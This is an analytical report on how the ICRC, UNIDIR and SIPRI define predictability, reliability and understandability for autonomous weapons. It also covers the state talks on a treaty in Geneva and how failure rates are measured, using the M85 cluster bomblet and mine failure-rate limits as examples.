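# Predictability, Reliability and Understandability of Weapon Systems

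## Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensor readings and the way its software processes them determine what it strikes. A weapon's appearance and sophistication do not affect whether it meets this definition. A buried landmine meets it because it detonates under whoever steps on it. A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if a human at a console picks the target and fires, even when the aircraft flies itself.

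Predictability, reliability and understandability are different properties, though people who debate weapons that select their own targets often treat them as a single requirement. A mine may be reliable because it explodes every time someone steps on it, but the soldier who buried it can't predict who that will be.

The definition covers more weapons than the phrase "killer robot" suggests. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same definition. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (October 2025, since updated) includes mines, the close-in guns that protect ships against missiles, similar systems that protect tanks, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area before they attack. It excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or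 lock on to a target that someone has already picked, as well as software that advises a human on targets. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition. In another 50, software recognised targets and a human decided whether to attack. The survey was not exhaustive and is now old, so 49 is best treated as a minimum.

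### From sensor reading to strike

Roboticists describe an autonomous machine as a closed loop of sensing, "thinking" and acting. Sensors collect information about the surroundings, control software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without waiting for a human. In a weapon, the processing step compares the sensor readings with a target profile, which is the set of readings that the weapon treats as a target. If they match, the weapon attacks. The profile is built into the software or, in a simple mine, the fuse. It can be as simple as a weight on a pressure plate, or it can combine the shape, heat, speed and direction of travel typical of one kind of military vehicle.

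Some warships carry a defensive gun that can select its own targets. Its radar tracks objects around the ship, and its software calculates each one's speed and whether it is heading for the ship. A small, fast object on a collision course matches the target profile, and in autonomous mode the gun fires at it without anyone's approval. Navies automated these guns because a missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

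An anti-radar loitering weapon, a cross between a missile and a drone, runs the same loop over a wider area. The operator launches it towards a region where enemy radars may be operating. The weapon circles while its receiver picks up radio signals, and its software compares each signal with a stored radio-frequency signature. If a signal matches, the weapon flies to the source and detonates. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the late 1980s, is an example.

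In both cases the profile describes a class of objects in terms that a sensor can measure. A sensor cannot detect that a radar belongs to enemy air defences, but it can measure the radar's frequency, so the designers use the frequency as a proxy. How well this works depends on what else in the area produces similar readings. According to the ICRC, a weapon set to the signature of a particular military submarine is unlikely to strike a merchant ship, but a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks used by fleeing civilians. This could happen even if the sensor and the software worked perfectly, because the profile contains nothing about who is inside the truck.

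### What the user does not know at activation

A soldier who fires a guided missile at a particular bridge knows at launch what the missile should hit, where the bridge is and roughly when the missile will reach it. The missile may steer itself, and it may miss, but a human chose the target before launch.

The user of a loitering weapon in autonomous mode chooses a target profile, an area and a length of time, but not the specific radar to attack. When she activates the weapon, she cannot know which radar it will attack, exactly where or when it will do so, or whether civilians will be nearby. The information that determines this either does not exist yet or has not reached the weapon, whose sensors receive it only after she has made her choices.

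Even a loitering weapon that never malfunctioned would leave its user just as uncertain about which radar it would hit. It helps to narrow what the weapon can choose from by limiting where and for how long it operates. If a ship's crew switches on its defensive gun for a few minutes in open sea, almost anything that matches the target profile will be an incoming missile, so it hardly matters that nobody can say in advance which missile the gun will hit. Far more objects could match the profile of a weapon that roams for hours over a populated coast.

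Militaries have mostly kept their use of autonomous weapons narrow. According to the ICRC, they typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers, and almost always with a human supervisor who can call off an attack. To do so, the supervisor needs to know what is going on and have a working link or control and enough time to use it. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them, as the ICRC noted in 2019. Mines are the major exception. Armed forces scattered them with far fewer limits, and the harm to civilians led states to conclude a treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 1997.

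The pattern may not hold. The ICRC's position paper describes a drift towards mobile, "offensive" loitering weapons, swarms and a wider range of targets. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports of autonomous weapons already on the battlefield. Such reports are hard to check. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always show how involved a human was in a given attack.

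### Written rules and learned behaviour

The software that compares readings with a profile can come about in two very different ways.

With rule-based software, engineers write the conditions down. If the signal lies between these two frequencies, and if it repeats at this rate, treat the source as a target. Another engineer can read the rule and work out, before anyone launches the weapon, which signals will set it off. (Long programs full of interacting rules can defeat their readers too, but the rules are at least there to read.)

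With machine learning, developers do not write the rule for identifying a target. To build a tank recogniser, they collect thousands of images and label each one as showing a tank or not. A training procedure then adjusts the numerical settings of a model, often a neural network with millions of them, until the model's outputs agree with the labels. The target profile is now an image class, defined only by what the trained model classifies as a tank. Developers can test the model with more images, but they cannot look up the condition that an object has to meet.

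Performance can therefore drop quickly in conditions outside the training data, including changes that a person would think irrelevant. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), adds that poor or biased data can lead to unpredictable outcomes, and that the "black box" character of such systems can hamper investigations after a suspected violation of the law. Some designs would let the software keep learning after activation, so the weapon might no longer behave as it did when its developers tested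 it.

In 2019 the ICRC said that existing autonomous weapons generally ran on simple, rule-based software. In its newer position paper, it says only that they may, but need not, rely on artificial intelligence (AI), and it describes a rapid integration of AI into targeting. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also describe conventional autonomous weapons as typically rule-based, but find that a growing number of deployed systems use machine learning. They list 26 military systems, 14 of them deployed, according to public data from 2019 to 2024.

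That list is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mixes weapons with command software that advises humans, and inclusion does not show that a learned model selects the target. Even for the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, the paper says only that it "reportedly" has AI-based autonomous targeting. The safest reading for 2025 and 2026 is that the established defensive and anti-radar systems mostly run on written rules and that learned software is spreading through newer ones. The public record does not show how often learned software picks a target without human approval.

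Rule-based weapons can be unpredictable in use even when they function predictably. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Harpy as an early weapon of a type that behaves predictably, because its tracking function is simple. The ICRC's 2019 report uses anti-radar loitering weapons as an example of high unpredictability, because the user does not know which radar the weapon will hit, when it will do so, or who will be nearby. These judgements do not conflict on the facts, because the first concerns how the weapon functions and the second concerns what happens when someone uses it.

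### Three legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Three of its rules come up throughout the debate.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm the attacker can expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to protect civilians.

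Each rule depends on facts about a particular strike, such as what the object is and who is near it. The user of an autonomous weapon lacks these facts when activating it, and they can change while the weapon is active. For example, a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a military objective only while the army uses it that way. The ICRC concludes that users must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and period of its operation. Whether anyone can do this depends heavily on how well they can foresee what the weapon will do, so predictability came to matter to lawyers.

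### The expert group in Geneva

States have discussed new rules mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that have indiscriminate effects or cause excessive suffering. It has 128 states party, and its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In 2016 these states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), open to all of them. In 2023, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, which lets any one delegation hold up the wording, and did not decide whether the instrument would be binding.

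The group first had to define its subject. The GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applies if a human set the target's parameters. The report that the group adopted on 4 September 2026 keeps the core of this description but refers to a system "capable of" doing these things in a way that results in loss of life. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari objects that "capable" could include parts of a sensor network that merely might contribute to an attack.

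The group needed more than a definition, because the same words cover both a ship's missile defence, which few states would give up, and a drone that uses a learned image recogniser to hunt people in a city. To separate tolerable weapons from intolerable ones, negotiators needed terms for how a weapon behaves and what its user can know about it. Drafts therefore referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch says that the final version dropped all four references and that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules.

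The terms are unlikely to stay out for long. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the treaty's Seventh Review Conference gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and continues to press for a ban on "unpredictable" autonomous weapons. Such a ban would spare the Harpy under one meaning of "unpredictable" but might cover it under another.

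The choice between reliability, predictability and understandability matters for individual responsibility as well as for treaties. Suppose a commander sends an anti-radar weapon over a stretch of coast for two hours, and it destroys a radar beside a crowded clinic. The weapon did not malfunction, and the commander knew how its seeker worked, but she had no way of knowing it would strike there. Whether she should be held responsible for the deaths depends on whether responsibility requires that the weapon worked as specified, that she could foresee what it would hit, or that she understood how it operated.

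## How the ICRC, UNIDIR and SIPRI define the terms

The commander whose anti-radar weapon struck beside a clinic could truthfully tell an inquiry that the weapon was predictable in one sense and unpredictable in another. She knew that its seeker would respond only to one kind of radar signal, but not which radar would send that signal or what stood next to it. The ICRC, UNIDIR and SIPRI have all tried to distinguish such senses for the diplomats in Geneva. They agree on much of the substance, but they divide it up differently and sometimes use the same word for different things.

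### Failure and foresight

The ICRC's definitions come from its 2019 report, which drew on a 2018 meeting with robotics and AI specialists. The ICRC also submitted this analysis to the expert group in Geneva.

The ICRC defines reliability as how consistently a weapon functions as intended, "without failures (malfunctions) or unintended effects". Reliability is a concern for every complex machine, but the ICRC regards predictability as a particular problem of autonomous systems.

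The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will function in any given circumstances of use, including the effects that will result. It calls this predictability in a broad sense, which means knowing the outcome of activating the weapon in a particular situation. One component is predictability in a narrow sense, which means knowing the process by which the weapon functions and carries out its task. The ICRC considers both important for complying with IHL.

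The ICRC also calls reliability a "narrower concept" than predictability, but by its own explanation a predictable weapon need not be reliable. A weapon can carry out its function reliably while its effects remain unpredictable, and a weapon whose functioning and likely effects are predictable can still fail often. For example, a soldier who throws an old hand grenade with a poor fuse knows where it will land and whom it would injure, but it may not explode.

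The phrase "unintended effects" in the definition makes sense only if it refers to the effects of a malfunction. Read literally, it would also cover a case where a weapon does exactly what its engineers specified but kills a passer-by whom its user never meant to harm, and that death would count against the weapon's reliability. The ICRC can't mean this, because it accepts that a mine can be highly reliable regardless of who steps on it. "As intended" has a similar problem, since the engineer and the user may have intended different things. It is safer to define reliability by the function set out in the weapon's specification.

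### The mine and the anti-radar weapon

The ICRC applies all three notions to two weapons, the first of which is the anti-personnel mine. A mine that always detonates under a certain weight is highly reliable. It is also highly predictable in the narrow sense, because the soldier who buries it knows that anything heavy enough will set it off. But it is highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because he does not know who or what will set it off, or when. The ICRC blames unpredictability in the broad sense for the indiscriminate effects that led to the 1997 ban. Better fuses would not have helped, because a more reliable mine is more dangerous to civilians who walk over it.

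The same three assessments apply to an anti-radar loitering weapon in autonomous mode. If it always detects the radar signature, flies to the source and detonates, it is very reliable. If it attacks only when it detects that type of signature, it is highly predictable in the narrow sense. It remains highly unpredictable in the broad sense, because its user cannot know in advance which radar it will find or who will be nearby.

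Both examples assume that the weapon does not fail, so they show that the user remains uncertain even when nothing goes wrong. The ICRC writes that such weapons "might be" reliable, and makes no claim about how often real ones fail. With a real weapon, the user also has to worry about malfunctions.

The two weapons are also unpredictable in different ways. The soldier who lays a mine knows where it will explode, provided that nobody moves it, but its target profile is so crude that a combatant, a child or a cow could trigger it. The user of the loitering weapon can be fairly confident that it will attack a radar, but she doesn't know where. Broad predictability covers what the weapon will strike, where, when, and what will be around it, and a user may know one of these and not the others. Whether a weapon is predictable in the broad sense therefore depends on which of these facts matter,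 and someone has to specify them.

### What it means to know the process

Narrow predictability is harder to define precisely. The ICRC defines it as knowledge of a process, but its examples show only knowledge of a response, such as knowing that a mine explodes when enough weight presses on it. A soldier can know this without knowing how the fuse turns pressure into a detonation.

Someone can also know a great deal about the process and little about the response. An engineer with full access to a neural network can read all of its numerical settings and follow the arithmetic from image to output, but may still be unable to say in advance which objects in an unfamiliar street it will classify as tanks. If the settings are fixed, the network will generally give the same output for the same image, so its response is as fixed as the mine's. But nobody can describe what the network will respond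 to in one sentence, as they can when telling a soldier what will set off the mine.

The ICRC does not always separate predictability from understandability when it discusses software. It describes rule-based algorithms as generally predictable in their output for a given input, and adds as a separate point that their programming is relatively transparent, so anyone with the source code can understand them. But it describes the machine learning process itself as unpredictable and connects this with the "black box", a system whose user can't tell how or why it produced an output. In that passage, narrow predictability means nearly the same as understandability.

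The ICRC implies that people need to know the process to foresee the outcome, since it makes narrow predictability a component of broad predictability. Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for stronger rules on weapons, argued similarly in a 2021 podcast that people need to understand the technology to predict what will happen, and must combine that understanding with information about the particular context.

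One of the ICRC's own comparisons shows that people can sometimes roughly predict the outcome of a process without understanding it. To explain reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error how to reach a goal, the ICRC describes a drop of water landing on top of an unknown mountain. Anyone who knows about gravity can predict that the drop will end up in the lake below, without knowing its route, what will happen along the way or when it will arrive. The ICRC intends this as a warning, which applies to weapons because what happens along the way may include killing someone. Whether a rough forecast is good enough depends on what people need it for.

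### Performance, actions and effects

*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Arthur Holland Michel, 2020), a study for UNIDIR, examines predictability and understandability in military AI. Its press release, *Mystery Machines* (UNIDIR, 2020), refers to "significant ambiguity" about what the two words mean for an intelligent system. A short summary, *UNIDIR new report on the predictability and understandability in military AI*, lists adopting a common taxonomy as the first of the study's five recommendations.

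Holland Michel distinguishes three kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how far a system performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or, for a system that learned from data, on its training data. This is easy to confuse with reliability. Imagine a seeker that recognises 60 of every 100 enemy radars in trials and 60 of every 100 in combat. It fails often, so it is unreliable, but its technical predictability is high because the trials gave an accurate picture of what it would do. A seeker that drops from 99 in trials to 80 in combat is the more reliable of the two in combat and the less technically predictable. (The numbers are invented.)

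Operational predictability is how far people can anticipate the system's individual actions in the conditions in which they use it. Good trial results do not provide this, because even if the seeker's recognition rate is the same in combat as in trials, the user cannot work out from it which radars the weapon will encounter on a given mission, in what order, or which one it will attack.

Predictability of effects is the degree to which people can foresee what a weapon will strike, when, where and with what harm. A weapon's actions can be predictable without its effects being predictable, and vice versa. For example, a ship's defensive gun may fire at an incoming missile exactly as the crew expects, while nobody can say whether the wreckage will fall on a fishing boat. But a navy that sends a swarm of small armed drones against a lone warship in an empty sea may not know which drone will attack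 first or from which side, yet be quite sure that the warship is the only thing they can hit.

Holland Michel treats understandability separately from all three. It is how well a particular person can grasp how a system works and why it does what it does. It therefore depends on the person as well as the machine. The engineer who designed a missile's seeker may understand it thoroughly, while the lieutenant who launches the missile does not. Training the lieutenant would make the weapon more understandable to him without changing the weapon.

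In its description of the study, UNIDIR makes the same distinction in everyday language, writing that AI should do what people expect, "and it must do so for intelligible reasons". A system could meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, an image recogniser might identify enemy vehicles correctly for months by detecting the mud they are always parked on. Its users could predict its behaviour quite well during those months without understanding it, and they would have no warning that it might fail on tarmac.

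### Why the user cannot know in advance

These definitions distinguish the things a user might fail to foresee, but they do not explain why foresight is so difficult with this class of weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, attributes the difficulty to the fact that a person activates the weapon, but something in the surroundings then triggers the use of force.

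Boulanin and colleagues consider even rule-based weapons hard to predict, both in how they function and in their effects. The designers set the response in advance ("if x happens, do y"), but the user does not know when or where x will happen.

Changes in a weapon's surroundings after activation make its behaviour harder to predict, and its design can add to the difficulty. Some people call a weapon "unpredictable by design" if it uses machine learning to adapt how it selects and attacks targets after activation. Boulanin and colleagues question whether the user of such a weapon could be reasonably certain how it will function.

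A better sensor would not solve the basic problem, because the weapon would be better at recognising x but the user still would not know where x is. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommend limits on how people use the weapon, control over its surroundings, and human supervision, which they say can reduce the unpredictability or "at least compensate" for it. Under their proposed legal standard, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires.

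Some experts at the 2019 workshop behind the report were more optimistic about technology. They argued that designers might one day build weapons that overcome these challenges, so that only a weapon's sophistication would limit its autonomy. Others replied that IHL requires people to make judgements in context, whatever the weapon can do. If every object a weapon could strike were a lawful target with no civilians nearby, it might be harmless for the user not to know which one it would strike. Both groups can accept this, but they disagree about whether software could ever achieve that result in a place full of civilians, and about whether a human would still have to make the judgement if it could.

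Both reports trace unpredictability to the weapon's surroundings, but the 2020 joint report does not independently support the ICRC's 2019 analysis, because Neil Davison prepared the earlier report and co-wrote the later one. On the predictability challenge, Boulanin and colleagues also call for the same two kinds of foresight, how the weapon will function and what effects will result, although they do not label them narrow and broad.

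### Where the terms match

The table starts from what someone might want to know about a weapon and gives the term that each source would use.

| What someone wants to know | ICRC (2019) | Holland Michel (2020) | Boulanin and colleagues (2020) | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it fail? | Reliability | Not one of his three kinds of predictability | Not part of the predictability challenge | No counterpart among the kinds of predictability |
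| Will it perform in use as it did in testing? | No separate term | Technical predictability | No separate term | None |
| What response will a given sensor reading produce? | Narrow predictability, judging by the examples | No exact equivalent | Fixed rules: "if x happens, do y" | Partial |
| What will it do in these conditions? | Part of broad predictability | Operational predictability | How the weapon will function in the circumstances of use | Partial |
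| What will it strike, when, where and with what harm? | Broad predictability | Predictability of effects | The effects that will result | Close |
| How does it work, and why did it do that? | Narrow predictability, judging by the definition | Understandability | No separate term | Partial |

The closest match is between the ICRC's broad predictability and Holland Michel's predictability of effects, but the ICRC's term covers more because it includes how the weapon functions as well as what results. A user who correctly foresaw that only the warship could be hit, but not which drone would hit it, would have predictability of effects in Holland Michel's scheme but only part of the ICRC's broad predictability.

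Narrow predictability appears in two rows because the ICRC's definition and examples do not quite agree. The definition resembles understandability, though without Holland Michel's attention to who understands the weapon. In the examples, the term means only that the user knows the weapon's fixed response to a given input. A mine easily meets this standard, and whether the soldier understands the mine hardly affects what he can foresee.

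Technical predictability has no counterpart in the ICRC's pair. It compares a weapon's performance on two occasions, and measuring it requires knowing neither the process inside the weapon nor the outcome of a particular attack. The ICRC discusses what testing can establish, but treats this as a difficulty for predictability and reliability together.

These differences in definition can lead specialists to misunderstand one another. A test engineer who reports that a weapon is predictable may mean that it performed in the field as it did in trials. A lawyer who uses the ICRC's definition could take this to mean that the user can foresee the harm to civilians, which the trials may never have examined.

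### The ICRC's wording in 2025 and 2026

In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC distinguishes reliability from predictability. It says that the risk of striking an unintended person or object depends on the weapon's reliability in the specific circumstances of use and on the predictability of its effects. Predictability of effects is the same as broad predictability. The ICRC does not use the labels "narrow" and "broad" in the paper's discussions of indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks, where the distinction would matter most.

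The paper also adds accuracy to the list. A weapon has to select its target reliably and then hit it. The ICRC breaks this performance into four requirements: the target profile must fit the legal definition of a military objective, the sensor must detect the right information, the software or fuse must respond to it properly, and the strike must land where it should. This breakdown covers a fault that the 2019 definition of reliability could miss. A weapon with a bad target profile could function exactly as its engineers intended and still attack the wrong class of object.

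The ICRC still includes knowledge of the process, but now mostly calls it understanding. A user must understand the weapon's sensors, its target profile and its potential effects in the circumstances, including the risk of error and how the weapon will react to enemy deception. This goes beyond knowing a fixed response, so it is closer to the 2019 definition of narrow predictability than the 2019 examples were.

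The 2019 report stressed that an algorithm's output can be predictable when its consequences are not. The 2025 paper is looser on this point, referring to predicting a weapon's "output", its "performance" and its "effects" without distinguishing them. It argues that a user who cannot understand, predict or explain the output lacks control over the effects. That is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know what will make a weapon fire can hardly control whom it hits. But a user who can predict the output may still lack control over the effects, as the mine shows. The ICRC deals with such cases separately, by requiring users to consider every strike that could occur while the weapon is active.

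In March 2026 the ICRC reissued the paper with an executive summary and what it describes as editorial updates. The main text still refers to weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "and" explain. The new summary calls for a ban on unpredictable weapons, which it describes as those whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict "or" explain. With functioning included, the wording again covers both senses from 2019, still without their labels. The ICRC does not present the summary as a change of position, so the new wording is weak evidence of one.

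### Transparency and trust

Branka Marijan's paper on military AI, *Through a Glass, Darkly*, treats transparency as a concept that includes explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. Usage varies, but explainability usually means that someone can obtain reasons for a system's output, and interpretability that a person can follow its inner workings directly.

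"Transparency" is a convenient heading for a policy discussion, because a government that wants to judge a weapon needs information about all of these properties. It is less useful as the name of a property of a weapon, because it obscures the differences between them. Explanations and access to source code may help a person understand a system. Publishing test results would show how often it fails but would not make it fail less. The commander could not have learned from any disclosure before launch which radar her weapon would find, because that information did not yet exist. Even a mine, which is about as transparent as a weapon can be, has unpredictable effects.

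*Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues* (2026), a summary of expert discussions from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, records a distinction between technical reliability and operational trust. Panellists described reliability as typically a measurable property of a system under specified conditions, and trust as something that varies with context and involves many parties. This usefully corrects the ICRC's 2019 dictionary definition of reliability, which begins with "the quality of being trustworthy", because people's trust in a weapon may not match its reliability and does not change how often it fails.

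### Terms used from here on

Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its specified function without failure, under stated conditions and for a stated time. It does not cover harm caused by a weapon that works as specified.

This report adds one of Holland Michel's three qualifiers to "predictability" wherever the difference matters. Technical predictability is the extent to which a weapon performs in use as it did in testing, in earlier use or on its training data. Operational predictability is the extent to which people can anticipate the weapon's individual actions under the conditions of use. Predictability of effects is the extent to which the user can foresee what the weapon will strike, when, where and with what harm. This depends on the surroundings as well as the weapon.

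Understandability is how well a particular person can grasp how a weapon works and why it does what it does, so anyone making a claim about it has to specify the person. The terms "narrow" and "broad" predictability are used only when discussing the ICRC's arguments, and "narrow" predictability there means knowledge of the process by which the weapon functions, as the ICRC defines it.

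## Reliability: how often the weapon fails

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a device will perform a specified function, under stated conditions, for a stated time. If T is the time of the device's first failure, its reliability over a period t is R(t) = P(T > t), where P is the probability under the stated conditions. For devices that work only once, reliability is simply the share that work when they should, and the failure rate is the share that don't. If 99 grenades in 100 explode when they should, the failure rate is 1%.

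Whoever calculates a weapon's reliability has to specify the function, the conditions and the time, and decide what counts as a failure. These decisions can change the figure as much as improving the weapon would. The M85, an Israeli bomblet, is a useful example because researchers have counted its failures both on a test range and after a war. An artillery shell carries 49 M85s, opens several hundred metres above the ground and scatters them over an area up to 200 metres across. Each should explode on impact, and if it does not, a self-destruct mechanism should set it off a few seconds later. The M85 does not select targets, so it is not an autonomous weapon, but reliability is calculated the same way for weapons that do.

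### Filling in the definition

A weapon with several functions can be reliable at one and not at another. A self-destructing mine, for example, should explode when somebody steps on it and destroy itself by a set date. If it always explodes when stepped on but rarely destroys itself on time, it is reliable for the soldier who laid it but still endangers the farmer who returns to the field.

Failure rates can depend on conditions that look like technical details. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes Norwegian tests in which the amount of propellant behind the shell made a difference. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which puts more stress on the bomblets. The failure rate was 0.92% with the weaker charge and 1.47% with the stronger one. Norway published the average, 1.11%, which was that low partly because the testers fired two thirds of the bomblets with the weaker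 charge.

Operating time matters most for the reliability of weapons that stay switched on. Suppose a ship's defensive gun breaks down on average once every 500 hours of operation, at a constant rate. The probability that it gets through a one-hour watch without breaking down is e^(−1/500), or about 99.8%. Over a 30-day patrol of continuous operation, the probability falls to e^(−720/500), or about 24%.

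Manufacturers and governments have also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Some counted only "hazardous" duds, meaning unexploded bomblets whose fuse had finished arming, and cited a rate of 0.06% for the M85. King and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical case in which 5,000 bomblets leave 350 duds, 35 of them armed. The failure rate is then 7%, but the "hazardous dud rate" is 0.7%.

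They reject the distinction, citing a test in which Norwegian defence scientists put unarmed duds in cement mixers for up to half an hour to imitate rough handling and transport. The scientists expected none to explode, but 18 of the 93 M85s did.

### When a wrong strike counts as a success

A reliability test compares what a weapon does with its specification. Suppose the specification of an anti-radar weapon requires it to detect a certain signal, fly to the source and land within five metres of it. In a war, the weapon detects a matching signal from a civilian weather radar and hits the middle of the antenna. This strike meets the specification, so recording it as a success would raise the weapon's reliability score.

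Dud rates have the same gap, because they count only the bomblets that do not explode. An M85 bomblet that explodes on impact in a crowded street counts as a success. King and colleagues point out that a limit on failures would not address the harm that cluster munitions cause across a wide area when they are used.

A better specification could count some strikes on the wrong target as failures. Designers might require the weapon to attack no more than one in 1,000 of the civilian radars it detects, and the strike on the weather radar would then count as a failure. To measure that rate, testers would need to put civilian radars on the range, of the kinds found where the army expects to fight. Even then, a seeker that responds only to the signal cannot distinguish an army's radar from an airport's if both are the same model.

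*Measuring Reliability*, a British training card produced with Dstl, the defence ministry's science laboratory, advises developers of military AI on setting reliability thresholds. It says that an AI system replacing people or an established system must be at least as reliable as what it replaces. This is a sensible minimum if both perform the same function. But a soldier who identifies a vehicle may also notice that its crew is trying to surrender, and a comparison based only on recognising vehicles would leave that out.

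### How many trials it takes

Testers cannot observe a failure probability directly, so they infer it from the failures they count. If a weapon fails with probability p in each trial, and the result of one trial does not affect another, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, the probability of 299 trials without a failure is 0.99^299, just under 5%. Testers who see no failures in 299 trials can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a weapon with a failure rate of 1% or more would produce that result less than 5% of the time.

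The same reasoning gives a rule for any number of clean trials, n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. About 300 clean trials therefore support a claim of "below 1%", and about 3,000 support "below 1 in 1,000". King and colleagues give the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995.

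Each failure increases the number of trials needed. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, testers need 473 trials if they see one failure, 628 if they see two and 773 if they see three. In a test of 10,000 bomblets, they can accept at most 83 duds, although 1% of 10,000 is 100. A result of 99 duds would be weak evidence that the rate is below 1%, because bomblets with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would leave fewer than 100 duds nearly half the time.

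Testing in such numbers is realistic for cheap bomblets but not for expensive weapons. An army that launches 30 loitering munitions without a failure can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 10%. King and colleagues expected statistically convincing live-fire tests to be too expensive for sensor-fuzed weapons, whose submunitions search for their own targets.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them from the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. Bomblets from one shell are not fully independent, because they share the same spin and opening height. If the shell opens too low, dozens may fail together. The problem can be worse with software, because a recogniser with fixed settings that misreads an image once will generally misread it every time, so running that image 300 times counts as only one trial.

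The test conditions matter as much as the number of trials. Three hundred trials on dry gravel without a failure support a claim only about the weapon's reliability on dry gravel. If soldiers then fire it into mud, the 3/n bound no longer applies, because the conditions of use differ from the test conditions, a problem known as distribution shift.

### Rules written as failure rates

The Technical Annex to the CCW's Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, sets legal limits on how often anti-personnel mines may fail. No more than 10% of activated mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each of these mines must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits, unless they lie in a marked, fenced and monitored area.

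These limits specify a function and a time, but the annex does not prescribe a test method or a number of trials. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer would have to leave about 3,000 mines in the ground for four months and find none still working to demonstrate the 120-day limit directly. Testing the two mechanisms separately would take fewer trials. Twenty-nine trials of the self-destruct mechanism without a failure would support a failure rate below 10%, and 299 trials of the backup without a failure would support one below 1%. Multiplying 10% by 1% gives one in 1,000.

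But the multiplication is valid only if the mechanisms fail independently, which is not always true. In the M85, for example, the self-destruct mechanism can work only after the bomblet has finished arming, and it uses the same detonator as the impact fuse, so a bad detonator disables both.

A mine that meets both limits is as dangerous as any other to someone who steps on it on the third day. The limits shorten the time the mine is dangerous, but they don't make it easier to foresee who will trigger it.

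The United States applied a similar standard to cluster munitions and then gave it up. In 2008 the Department of Defense adopted a policy of reducing their failure rate to 1% or less after 2018 (Congressional Research Service, *Cluster Munitions*, 2019). Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes a description of this standard as an "unwaiverable requirement". In November 2017, a year before the policy would have taken full effect, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it. Under the new policy, the department would keep its existing cluster munitions until it had better ones, and in extreme situations commanders could use those that missed the 1% standard.

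The 2017 policy still appears to apply. When the head of US Central Command condemned Iran's cluster munitions as "inherently indiscriminate" in March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* (2026) noted that his remarks contradicted current US policy. US law also prohibits transfers of munitions with a dud rate above 1%, according to Truthout's *Human Rights Groups Call on Congress to Stop Purchase of Israeli Cluster Bombs* (2026), which says the transfers to Ukraine that began in 2023 appeared to break this law. Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine* estimates from clearance work that M42 and M46 bomblets, two older American types, fail at least 20% of the time. In 2026 the US disclosed plans for another transfer to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under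 Pressure* (2026).

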